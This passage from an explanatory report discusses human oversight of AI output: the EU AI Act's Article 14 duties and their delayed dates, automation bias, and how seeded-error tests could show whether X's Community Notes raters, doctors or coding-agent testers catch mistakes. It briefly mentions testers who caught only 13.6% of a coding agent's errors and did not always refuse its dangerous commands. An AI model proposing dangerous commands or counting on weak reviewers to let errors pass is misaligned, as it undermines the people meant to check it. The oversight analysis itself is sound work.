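The lack of known answers to check ratings against may matter most. Developers can test an agent's code, although only 38% of those surveyed relied on automated tests when reviewing it. A diagnosis often becomes clear with time. If raters on X all make the same mistake, they may never find out.

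### The legal duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (European Commission, *Article 14*).

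High-risk systems fall into two groups. Stand-alone systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The other group is AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. A program that drafts corrections to social media posts doesn't obviously belong to either group, so Article 14 probably doesn't cover Community Notes. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary coding assistant either.

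The article doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The law also softened a separate duty on staff training. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

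Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors overseers must catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, points out that the companies providing the systems have the duty to make awareness of the bias possible, and argues that this neglects design and context as causes. The evidence from doctors and developers supports that criticism. Awareness didn't protect the trained doctors in Pakistan, and how often testers refused dangerous commands varied with how many requests they had already seen.

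*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests regulators could use, from simple checklists to expensive measurements of whether oversight works. A checklist might confirm that the screen has a warning and a stop button. Planting errors in the doctors' drafts is one of the expensive measurements. A company could pass the checklist while its staff missed two errors in three.

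The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border and migration authorities. If each reviewer independently misses two thirds of false matches, both will miss about 44% of them. That is better than one reviewer but still poor, and it would be worse if the same resemblance fooled both. Unlike with X's scorer, though, one reviewer's objection is enough to stop the action.

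### What a result on notes would imply elsewhere

If X ran a seeded-error test and its raters approved most of the true notes and few of the false ones, that would be good evidence that a large, politically mixed group can check short claims about public events. It wouldn't show that a doctor alone with a patient's record catches errors, because nobody from an opposing side checks the doctor's work and nobody else can look up the answer. A hospital could pay for several independent reviewers, but it couldn't reproduce the political disagreement among X's raters.

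Success would be somewhat more useful for model training. It would support Li and colleagues' proposal to collect approvals from people who usually disagree, at least for answers that a person can check with a search. It would be weak evidence that the method works for a long program or a technical argument that most raters can't follow, since raters who disagree about politics can still lack the expertise to judge it. Those outputs would still need to be tested.

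If raters approved false notes nearly as often as true ones, that would weaken the hope that adding more reviewers, or more varied ones, can make up for reviewers who don't check. That hope matters most in model training, where raters often judge text as quickly as people on X do. The result wouldn't prove that doctors are careless, because volunteers have less training and less at stake, and it wouldn't count against tests that run a program to see whether it works.

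The reason for the failure would matter too. If raters approved false notes because checking the evidence meant opening a link, designers of medical and coding tools should take that seriously, since their users face the same obstacle. If raters approved them out of political loyalty, the result would have little relevance to a clinic.

The professional results also give some idea of how well raters might do. In the worked example with 20 raters, about 7% of false notes would pass if each rater caught errors one time in three, as the primary-care doctors did. If raters caught only 13.6% of errors, as the testers of the coding agent did, about 55% would pass. Both figures again assume that raters miss errors independently. Until someone runs the test on X, we can't reliably tell which group its raters resemble more.
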